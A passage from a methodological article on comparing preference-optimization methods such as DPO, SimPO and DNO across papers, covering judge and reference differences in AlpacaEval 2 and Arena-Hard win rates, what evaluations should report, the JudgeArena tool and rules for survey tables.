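| Llama-3.1-8B, Instruct | Chen and colleagues | AlpacaEval prompts, Mistral Large as judge | 64.2 | 54.3 | −9.9 |
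| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | Chen and colleagues | AlpacaEval prompts, Mistral Large as judge | 25.1 | 18.6 | −6.5 |

Chen and colleagues' setup differs from the SimPO paper's in several ways, including the judge, so their results don't show which difference matters. They do rule out the general claim that SimPO beats DPO by about four points. A defensible version would limit the claim to LC win rate under the standard AlpacaEval 2 protocol for the Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 models.

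Differences between methods can also be similar across papers, even when the win rates themselves differ. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained models from Mistral Base with DPO, SLiC-HF and CPO. Their LC win rates for DPO and SLiC-HF are about two points lower than in the SimPO paper, but DPO's lead over SLiC-HF is 4.2 points in both papers. DPO's lead over CPO is 4.1 points in their paper and 5.3 in the SimPO paper.

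DPO's leads over SLiC-HF and CPO don't carry over to Luo and colleagues' other test, Arena-Hard v0.1 with GPT-4.1 as the judge. DPO, SLiC-HF and CPO score 19.0%, 19.1% and 19.2% on it, compared with 10.4%, 7.3% and 6.9% in the SimPO paper. The training procedure also affects the gap between methods. Luo and colleagues mainly study a small change to each update step, and adding it to both DPO and CPO reduced DPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 from 4.1 points to 0.6. Even when two papers find the same difference between methods, that difference may depend on choices both papers happened to share.

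### Converting a win rate to another reference

Sometimes two papers share a judge but use different reference answers. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, log-odds add along a chain of models, so a survey can convert one paper's win rates to the other's reference:

logit P(A beats C) = logit P(A beats B) + logit P(B beats C)

Suppose a model beats its starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 65% of the time. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a raw win rate of 25.3% against GPT-4 Turbo. Adding the logits (log-odds) of these two win rates gives 0.62 − 1.08 = −0.46, which corresponds to a win rate of about 39% against GPT-4 Turbo.

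This calculation gives every model a single strength, which follows from Luce's choice axiom. Under this 1959 principle from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, the odds between two options don't depend on what other options are available. The axiom tends to fail when options are nearly identical. People comparing two recordings of the same piece of music can focus on the few differences between them, so the better recording may win more often than its general appeal would suggest.

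Bakshi and colleagues tested the chain rule with 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models. For each pair of models, they compared the direct log-odds with the log-odds implied by their results against shared opponents. If the rule holds, the direct log-odds should rise with the implied log-odds at a slope of 1.

| Relationship between the models | Slope |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.99 |
| Same company, different generation | 1.10 |
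| Same generation, different size | 1.23 |
| Versions of the same model | 1.28 |

The rule works well on average for unrelated models, but direct votes between related models are more one-sided than it predicts. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. The gap was larger for two versions of Yi-Large. In only 229 votes, yi-large-preview beat yi-large 65% of the time, compared with the predicted 55%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 shows the same tendency, with wider margins of error.

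This makes the conversion above less reliable, because a preference-trained model is a near-copy of its starting model. When Bakshi and colleagues jointly estimated the models' strengths and the effect of being related, the log-odds of a win between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as large as their strengths implied, or 1.19 times with ties counted as half a win. If the same held for a model and its starting point, the 65% would overstate their difference in strength. Dividing its log-odds by 1.37 or 1.19 before adding gives a converted win rate of 35% or 36% instead of 39%. An error of three or four points is about as large as SimPO's usual lead over DPO.

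Nobody has measured the right multiplier for this case. Most of Bakshi and colleagues' evidence comes from people's votes. They also ran experiments with language-model judges, but those mainly tested how adding a third answer changes a choice. They found a similar effect when they pooled choices across prompts and a weaker one within individual prompts.

Adding log-odds can fail for win rates averaged across prompts, even if it works perfectly on each prompt. Suppose models A, B and C are equally good on half the prompts. On the other half, A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time. Overall, A beats B 72.5% of the time, and B beats C at the same rate. Adding the log-odds of these averages predicts that A beats C 87% of the time. The true figure is about 75%, because A still beats C only half the time on the prompts where the models are equal.

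Conversion is therefore a reasonable way to get a rough idea of how two unrelated models compare under one judge. It doesn't correct for differences between judges, and it is too imprecise to rank two variants of DPO. If the answers are available, judging them directly is safer.

### A warning from research on search engines

Information retrieval researchers, who study search engines, faced a similar problem earlier. In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) collected results from papers at two major conferences between 1998 and 2008. The papers used test collections from TREC, a series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each collection has fixed documents, queries and human judgments of which documents are relevant.

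Armstrong and colleagues found little evidence that search had improved over the decade, although dozens of papers reported improvements, many of them statistically significant. The baselines in those papers were generally weak, and many scored below the median system from the original TREC evaluation. Few experiments beat the best automatic system from that evaluation.

Each paper may have correctly reported that its method beat its baseline, but the gains didn't accumulate, because researchers kept returning to weak baselines. Adding up the reported leads in a survey of preference optimization could create the same illusion of progress. A method that beats a well-tuned DPO baseline by three points may be better than one that beats an undertuned DPO baseline by ten.

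Armstrong and colleagues could detect the problem because raw scores on the same TREC collection were comparable across papers. The relevance judgments were fixed, and the scores didn't depend on an opponent. Win rates aren't comparable in this way, but printing the baseline's win rate next to each lead still helps. A DPO baseline of 8.7% on Llama 3 Base would look suspicious beside the 18.2% and 19.2% from two other runs on the same benchmark.

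### What a rough table is good for

A table of raw win rates is still worth making, at least as a first step. It takes a few hours instead of weeks of computing, and it can reveal effects that are much larger than the differences between protocols. In the Llama 3 Instruct setting, for example, labeling preferences with ArmoRM instead of PairRM raised DPO's LC win rate by 7.9 points in Meng and colleagues' tests and by 11.7 in Wu and colleagues'. Both gains are larger than SimPO's lead over DPO in either paper's Llama 3 tests.

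A large effect may appear on only one benchmark. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the ArmoRM labels raised DPO's raw win rate on Arena-Hard by only 2.7 points, and they lowered its style-adjusted win rate from 31.9% to 26.1%. A table that reported only AlpacaEval results would make the new labels look like a clear improvement.

A raw gap of less than about seven points between papers is weak evidence that one method is better than the other, even if their protocols appear to match. This threshold is based on the eleven cases above in which a second team trained DPO or SimPO with nearly the same recipe and reported an LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The two teams' figures differ by 2.1 points on average and by as much as 6.5. If the judge or starting model differs, the gap would have to be much larger to be good evidence.

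A rough table is also useful for finding missing experiments. SimPO's largest lead over DPO in the SimPO paper, 6.4 LC points, is on Mistral Base. Luo and colleagues used that setting but didn't test SimPO. Chen and colleagues tested a fine-tuned Mistral-7B with a different judge and found SimPO 6.5 points behind DPO. Researchers could train models with each method several times from the same Mistral checkpoint, then have both a current GPT model and Mistral Large judge all the answers. This would help show whether the judge or the training explains the reversal.

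## Report enough for others to compare

Many of the gaps described so far involve details that researchers knew when they ran the test but didn't publish. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) show how much such details can matter. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Direct Nash Optimization (DNO). In each round of DNO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, GPT-4o rates them along with its own answer, and the model trains on the resulting pairs with the DPO loss. With GPT-4o as the judge, the final model has four AlpacaEval 2 win rates, in percent.

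| Reference outputs | LC | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 70.2 | 74.6 |

A survey column headed "AlpacaEval 2" could contain any of these numbers. Tsai and colleagues warn that none of them is comparable with the public leaderboard or with other papers, because they replaced both the standard judge and the standard reference. They also list what they changed, so survey writers can classify the numbers correctly.

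### What to record

A published win rate needs at least twelve pieces of information.

| Field | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Benchmark release, number of valid judgments, LC or raw | One benchmark name covers several tests and two measures |
| Judge's dated version, prompt and output format | Another judge can score the same answers differently |
| Reference outputs | A win rate has no meaning without its opponent |
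| Starting checkpoint and its own win rate | A strong model may score well before any training |
| Preference data, including who wrote and labelled the answers | New labels can add more points than a new method |
| Settings tried, and the rule for choosing among them | A poorly tuned baseline makes a rival look better |
| Temperature, sampling rule, length limit and chat template | These settings change the answers that the judge sees |
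| Package versions | Defaults and bugs change between releases |
| Average and median answer length | Judges tend to favour long answers |
| Standard error | A small lead may be due to chance |
| Number of training runs | A single run may be unusually good or bad |
| Files with every answer and judgment | Other teams can check the result or judge the answers again |

The preference-data field has to name the model that labelled the answers. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, tested several methods in which the model writes new answers during training and a reward model scores them. They first used a reward model they had trained themselves, then repeated the experiment with a public one. These are LC win rates for three of the methods, all trained from the same version of Llama 3.1 8B.

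| Method | Their own reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 40.5 | 49.0 |
| SELM | 40.1 | 36.6 |
| Online DPO | 40.0 | 40.1 |

(Online DPO applies DPO to the model's new answers, and SELM ranks the new answers together with stored ones.)

With the first reward model, the three methods are within about half a point of each other. With the second, they differ by up to 12.4 points. Some of the change may be chance, since the paper doesn't report how many times each model was trained. But if a survey listed only the method and the starting model, its readers could not explain the change.

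The labelling model may also be related to the judge. In the DNO experiments, GPT-4o rated the training answers and then judged the finished model. Replacing it as the rater with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct reduced the gain in LC win rate from 13.6 points to 8.4. GPT-4o may be a better rater, or it may favour models trained on its own ratings, and Tsai and colleagues say their results can't separate the two explanations. They cite *Preference leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which measured this kind of bias and found an average score of about 24% when one model generated the data and judged the results, compared with 3% to 9% when the two models only belonged to the same family. Those figures come from other settings, so they can't be used to correct these win rates.

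The standard error needs a label too. AlpacaEval's software prints one for the raw win rate and another for the LC win rate, but the second measures only how well the length regression fits. In the DNO experiments, the LC standard error never exceeded 0.26 points, while the standard error of the final Llama model's raw win rate was 1.76 points. Anyone who mistook the 0.26 for sampling error would treat a one-point lead as significant.

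Counts of wins, losses and ties make such errors easier to catch. The final Llama model won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one. Its raw win rate is 388.5/805, or 48.3%, and anyone can recalculate the standard error from the same counts. Elsewhere, Tsai and colleagues put the raw standard error at up to 1.9 points, slightly more than 805 judgments can produce. They may have rounded up generously, or some runs may be missing a few judgments. The number of valid judgments for each run would show which explanation is right.

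Average length can mislead when a few answers are extremely long. The DNO-trained Llama model's answers average 3,786 characters, but the median is 2,796. About 5% of the answers reached or nearly reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, so some probably stop mid-sentence.

Researchers should fill in the record while they run the experiment, because they may not be able to reconstruct it later. Tsai and colleagues ran their experiments in 2024 and published them in November 2026. For the runs with open-weight raters, they no longer know which model wrote the reference-quality answers that DNO adds to the training data. They also leave open whether they chose the learning rate using the same win rates they report. The two learning rates they tried gave win rates against GPT-4-0613 that differed by 5 to 10 points.

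They ran DNO on the same Llama model more than once, and the results show why the last few fields matter. Their main run reached an LC win rate of 45.3% against GPT-4o. A run in the configuration they used for most of their ablations reached 43.9%, with answers about 40% longer. A third run, with separate training scripts and a cap on the number of training steps, reached 37.7%. A survey would list all three as "DNO, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2".

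### Papers that report "AlpacaEval 2"

The next table applies the record to two papers that both say they use AlpacaEval 2.

| Field | Tsai and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Release and prompts | Software version 0.6.5, 805 prompts | 805 prompts |
| Judge | GPT-4o, late July to December 2024, with a named prompt | "GPT-4o-latest" |
| Reference outputs | New answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4o-2024-05-13 |
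| Starting checkpoints | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both named |
| Preference data | UltraFeedback prompts, new answers, ratings mostly from GPT-4o | UltraFeedback, plus new answers scored by a reward model |
| Tuning | Two learning rates, selection rule unclear | Final values |
| Decoding | Temperature 0.001, up to 4,096 tokens | Benchmark's default temperature, up to 4,096 tokens |
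| Package versions | Most | None |
| Answer length | Average for every model | None |
| Standard error | Yes, for raw win rates | None |
| Training runs | One | Not stated |
| Released files | None mentioned | Code |

Neither paper uses the standard judge or reference, and neither identifies the exact version of its judge. Tsai and colleagues at least give the months in which they ran the tests, which narrows the possibilities. The name "GPT-4o-latest" is less informative, because it can refer to a different model from one month to the next. Yang and colleagues also name two different opponents for Arena-Hard. The main text gives a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo and the appendix GPT-4-0314, a much weaker model, so someone writing a survey can't tell which opponent their Arena-Hard win rates were measured against.

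More detail helps only if it is correct. The paper discussed earlier whose "re-run" baselines match the SimPO paper's figures reports the judge's exact version, the sampling settings and several package versions. But it names text-davinci-003, the reference for AlpacaEval 1, as the reference on AlpacaEval 2. This is implausible given the raw win rate of 25.3% it lists for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The SimPO paper reports the same win rate for that model against GPT-4 Turbo, and even Alpaca-7B, a far weaker model, won 26.5% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003.

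Qu and colleagues use the phrase "official settings" for AlpacaEval 2, which isn't a complete entry either, now that OpenAI has shut down the official judge. They do list LC and raw win rates in separate columns, which many papers don't. They also calculated 95% confidence intervals from the judgments on individual prompts for their tests on Anthropic-HH dialogues, but not for the AlpacaEval 2 results in their table. Adding them would take a few lines of code if the per-prompt judgments still exist.

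Survey writers have to check a paper's results table and description of the experiments before they copy a number, because abstracts normally leave out details needed for comparison. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of DPO that gives more weight to the beginning of an answer. Its abstract reports gains over DPO of 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.3 to 9.7 on Arena-Hard, but omits the judge, the opponent, and whether the AlpacaEval gains are in raw or LC win rate.

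### Software can fill in much of the record

Lushtaku and colleagues built JudgeArena, the software they used to compare Arena-Hard releases, partly to solve this problem. It runs AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and a multilingual version of Arena-Hard with any judge the user chooses, including open-weight models on the user's own machine. Each run saves the judgments, the results and a description of how it produced them.

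That description includes the exact command, all settings (even those left at their defaults), the start and end times, and the versions of the packages and the JudgeArena code. It also includes hashes of the judge's prompt and of the list of benchmark prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and almost any change to the text produces a different code, so two teams can confirm that they used the same judge prompt by comparing the hashes.

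The sample record in the paper covers 30 comparisons, with 3 wins, 2 ties, 23 losses and 2 missing judgments, and gives a win rate of 14.3%. The software must have left out the missing judgments, because counting each tie as half a win gives (3 + 1)/28, or 14.3%. Counting the missing judgments as losses would give 13.3%. Two teams that handled missing judgments differently could report different win rates from the same results, and a record like this lets readers see why.

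For the larger test of eight models, a table of win rates alone would also leave out two relevant facts. The judge saw each pair of answers once, in a fixed order, so any preference for one position would push all the win rates in the same direction. The length limit also affected some models far more than others. About 24% of the answers from EuroLLM-1.7B ended exactly at the limit, compared with 0.1% for Olmo-3-7B.

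JudgeArena's default judge prompt asks for a score from 0 to 10 for each answer and converts the two scores into a probability:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 · (s_B − s_A)))

If answer B gets 8 points and answer A gets 6, the probability is 65%; if they get 10 and 1, it is 94%. This way of turning scores into probabilities differs from the official AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard methods, which is one reason JudgeArena's scores don't match the published leaderboards. Lushtaku and colleagues expect different versions of JudgeArena to disagree as well. They advise rerunning every method for each comparison, because "numbers can never be pulled from a table" unless the software versions match exactly. Survey authors mostly copy numbers from tables instead.

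They compared the judges' verdicts with people's votes on 2,000 pairs of answers from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). With the default prompt, seven judges had a Cohen's kappa between 0.11 and 0.17. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, these values would mean the judge and the voter agreed on 55% to 59% of the pairs.

People don't do much better than the judges on this kind of data. When the researchers labelled 200 examples themselves, they got a kappa of 0.2. They write that the judges outperform this value, but all the judges in their results are below it. Agreement is probably low because the task is hard. The researchers used 20 popular models of similar quality, and each vote came from one person with their own tastes.

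The open-weight judges did as well as the proprietary ones. Gemma 4 31B tied with Gemini 3.1 Flash for the highest kappa and was the cheapest judge tested, at $0.25 per thousand judgments. The most expensive, a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, cost $4.16 per thousand and had a kappa of 0.15. Most of the differences in kappa are too small to rank the judges, but the results suggest that an open judge doesn't have to be worse than a proprietary one.

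JudgeArena can also estimate a model's Elo rating. With the default judge, the estimates for 20 models differed from ratings based on human votes by 54 points on average. If the estimated gap between two equally good models were off by that much, one would appear to win 58% of the time. The estimates are accurate enough to place a new model among very different ones, but not to rank two variants of DPO.

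### What evaluation logs and error bars leave out

Automatic logging isn't yet the norm. Lushtaku and colleagues compared six evaluation packages and found that only Lighteval, Evalchemy and their own package recorded adequate metadata. The original software for AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench did not. Lushtaku and colleagues were promoting a competing package, so other teams might judge adequacy differently.

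Even a complete evaluation log omits some of what a preference-optimization paper needs to report. JudgeArena evaluates finished models, so its log identifies the model but has no fields for the starting checkpoint, the preference data, the settings tried during tuning or the number of training runs. Readers need this information to decide whether a result reflects the method.

General advice on statistics has a similar limit. Miller's formulas for error bars cover the uncertainty from choosing prompts and sampling answers. They don't measure how much a second training run would change the scores, because they use only the scores of existing models. A paper that follows Miller's advice and includes a JudgeArena log would still need a short description of how each model was trained and tuned.

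### Rules for survey tables

A survey can't add details that the original papers left out, but it can stop omitting the ones they include. Its results table needs columns for the judge, the reference outputs, the starting model and the preference data. If these would make the table too wide, the survey can group results that share a protocol and describe each protocol once.

Within a block, the survey should print the method's win rate next to those of the starting model and the DPO baseline from the same paper. The lead over DPO is the number to read first, since it compares two results from one paper. The survey should never bold the highest number across more than one block, because that encourages readers to make the comparison the blocks are meant to prevent. Even within a block, bold type is misleading if the lead is smaller than the noise.

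Copied and untraceable numbers need visible marks. Tsai and colleagues, for example, list results from the original DNO paper by Rosset and colleagues beside their own, but in a separate column labelled as for reference only, with a "~" before approximate values. A survey could use a small "c" for numbers taken from a later paper instead of the original, in addition to the "untraced" mark described earlier.

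Here is a specimen, starting with the protocols.

| Block | Judge | Reference outputs | Starting model | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | gpt-4-1106-preview | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | UltraFeedback |
| B | "GPT-4o-latest" | GPT-4o-2024-05-13 | Llama-3.1-8B, Tülu 3 fine-tuned version | UltraFeedback |
| C | To be checked | GPT-4 Turbo | Orca-2.5, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B | To be checked |

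The results follow, in percent. "Before" is the starting model's win rate.

| Block | Method | Measure | Before | DPO | Method's win rate | Lead over DPO | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | SimPO | LC | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | +3.8 | Meng and colleagues |
| A | IPO | LC | 6.2 | 18.2 | 14.4 | −3.8 | Meng and colleagues |
| B | SimPO | LC | 17.3 | 25.2 | 38.2 | +13.0 | Yang and colleagues |
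| B | IPO | LC | 17.3 | 25.2 | 23.5 | −1.7 | Yang and colleagues |
| C | DNO | Raw | – | 18.2 c | 25.0 c | +6.8 c | Rosset and colleagues, copied from Tsai and colleagues |

An ordinary survey table might list SimPO at 22.0% and 38.2% and leave readers wondering how it improved by 16 points. The specimen shows that the judge, the opponent and the starting model all changed. It also shows that the two papers agree that SimPO is better than DPO and IPO is worse, although SimPO's lead is more than three times as large in block B.

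That 13-point lead is a reason to check the tuning. Yang and colleagues list a β of 0.1 for their DPO-style training. In Qu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 Base, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 cut DPO's LC win rate by more than half. The best β may differ between setups, but it's quite possible that a better-tuned DPO baseline would have closed much of the gap.

Block C is mostly unanswered questions, which a finished survey should answer from the original paper. Until then, leaving the gaps visible in the row is more useful than putting 25.0% in the same column as the LC win rates.

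### Cost, space, retired judges and overfitting

The number of training runs could require the most work of any field, if researchers feel pressured to train every model several times. One complete DNO run took Tsai and colleagues 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs and about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, so two more runs of every configuration would have been a lot to ask. But researchers only have to report the number, and "one" is an acceptable answer. Readers then know to be cautious about small leads. A reasonable compromise is to repeat only the new method and its closest rival.

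The other fields add little storage or expense. If answers average 2,000 characters, all 805 take up about 1.6 megabytes. At the price Lushtaku and colleagues report for Gemma 4 31B, using it as a second judge of those answers would cost about 20 cents.

If a team does only one thing, it should release the answers and the judgments. Readers could then calculate the answer lengths, the standard error and the correlation between two models' scores, and have a new judge compare the same answers. They couldn't work out the preference data or the tuning, but a paper can describe those in a few sentences.

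Space isn't a serious obstacle either. This is the complete record for the DNO-trained Llama model:

> The evaluation used AlpacaEval 0.6.5 with 805 prompts and measured both length-controlled (LC) and raw win rates. The judge was GPT-4o (July–December 2024, exact version unknown), with the alpaca_eval_gpt4 prompt and temperature 0. The reference answers also came from GPT-4o at temperature 0. Training started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has an LC win rate of 31.7%. The training data consisted of UltraFeedback prompts with answers from the model and GPT-4o, rated by GPT-4o. Tuning covered two learning rates, with β fixed at 0.1. The evaluated answers were generated in vLLM with the chat template, temperature 0.001 and a limit of 4,096 tokens. Their mean length was 3,786 characters and their median was 2,796. The raw win rate has a standard error of 1.76 percentage points. The results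 come from one training run, and no files are available.

It takes fewer than 100 words and would fit in an appendix or below a table. Package versions and the full judge prompt can go in a file with the code.

Retired judges are a harder problem, because nobody can run gpt-4-1106-preview again, however well a paper describes it. Stored judgments preserve its results, and a current judge can compare the stored answers with new ones. An open-weight judge only partly solves the problem, since Lushtaku and colleagues note that some GPU calculations vary slightly even with identical settings. They also ran Gemma through a hosting service, so a team that wants to reproduce their results as closely as possible should save the weights and find out how the service ran the model.

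The strongest objection to a shared protocol is that if every paper uses the same 805 AlpacaEval prompts and the same judge for years, researchers will gradually choose methods that suit those prompts and that judge, even if nobody cheats. Training data can also contain the test prompts. Tsai and colleagues searched their processed training data and found 13 of the 805 prompts word for word, but they didn't search for reworded versions.

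A team that chooses its own protocol can adjust it until a particular method looks good. Lushtaku and colleagues acknowledge this risk with JudgeArena's settings, and they rely on a default judge for each benchmark and on published settings to discourage it. Fixing the judge and prompt before seeing any results would be a stricter safeguard.

A paper can add to the record without freezing its protocol by reporting one result under a widely used protocol, so that others can compare it, and another on prompts that nobody has used for tuning. Lushtaku and colleagues suggest ComparIA, a French government website where people vote on models' answers, as a possible source because it keeps collecting new prompts. If a method beats DPO on the old prompts but not on the new ones, its lead probably comes from fitting the benchmark.
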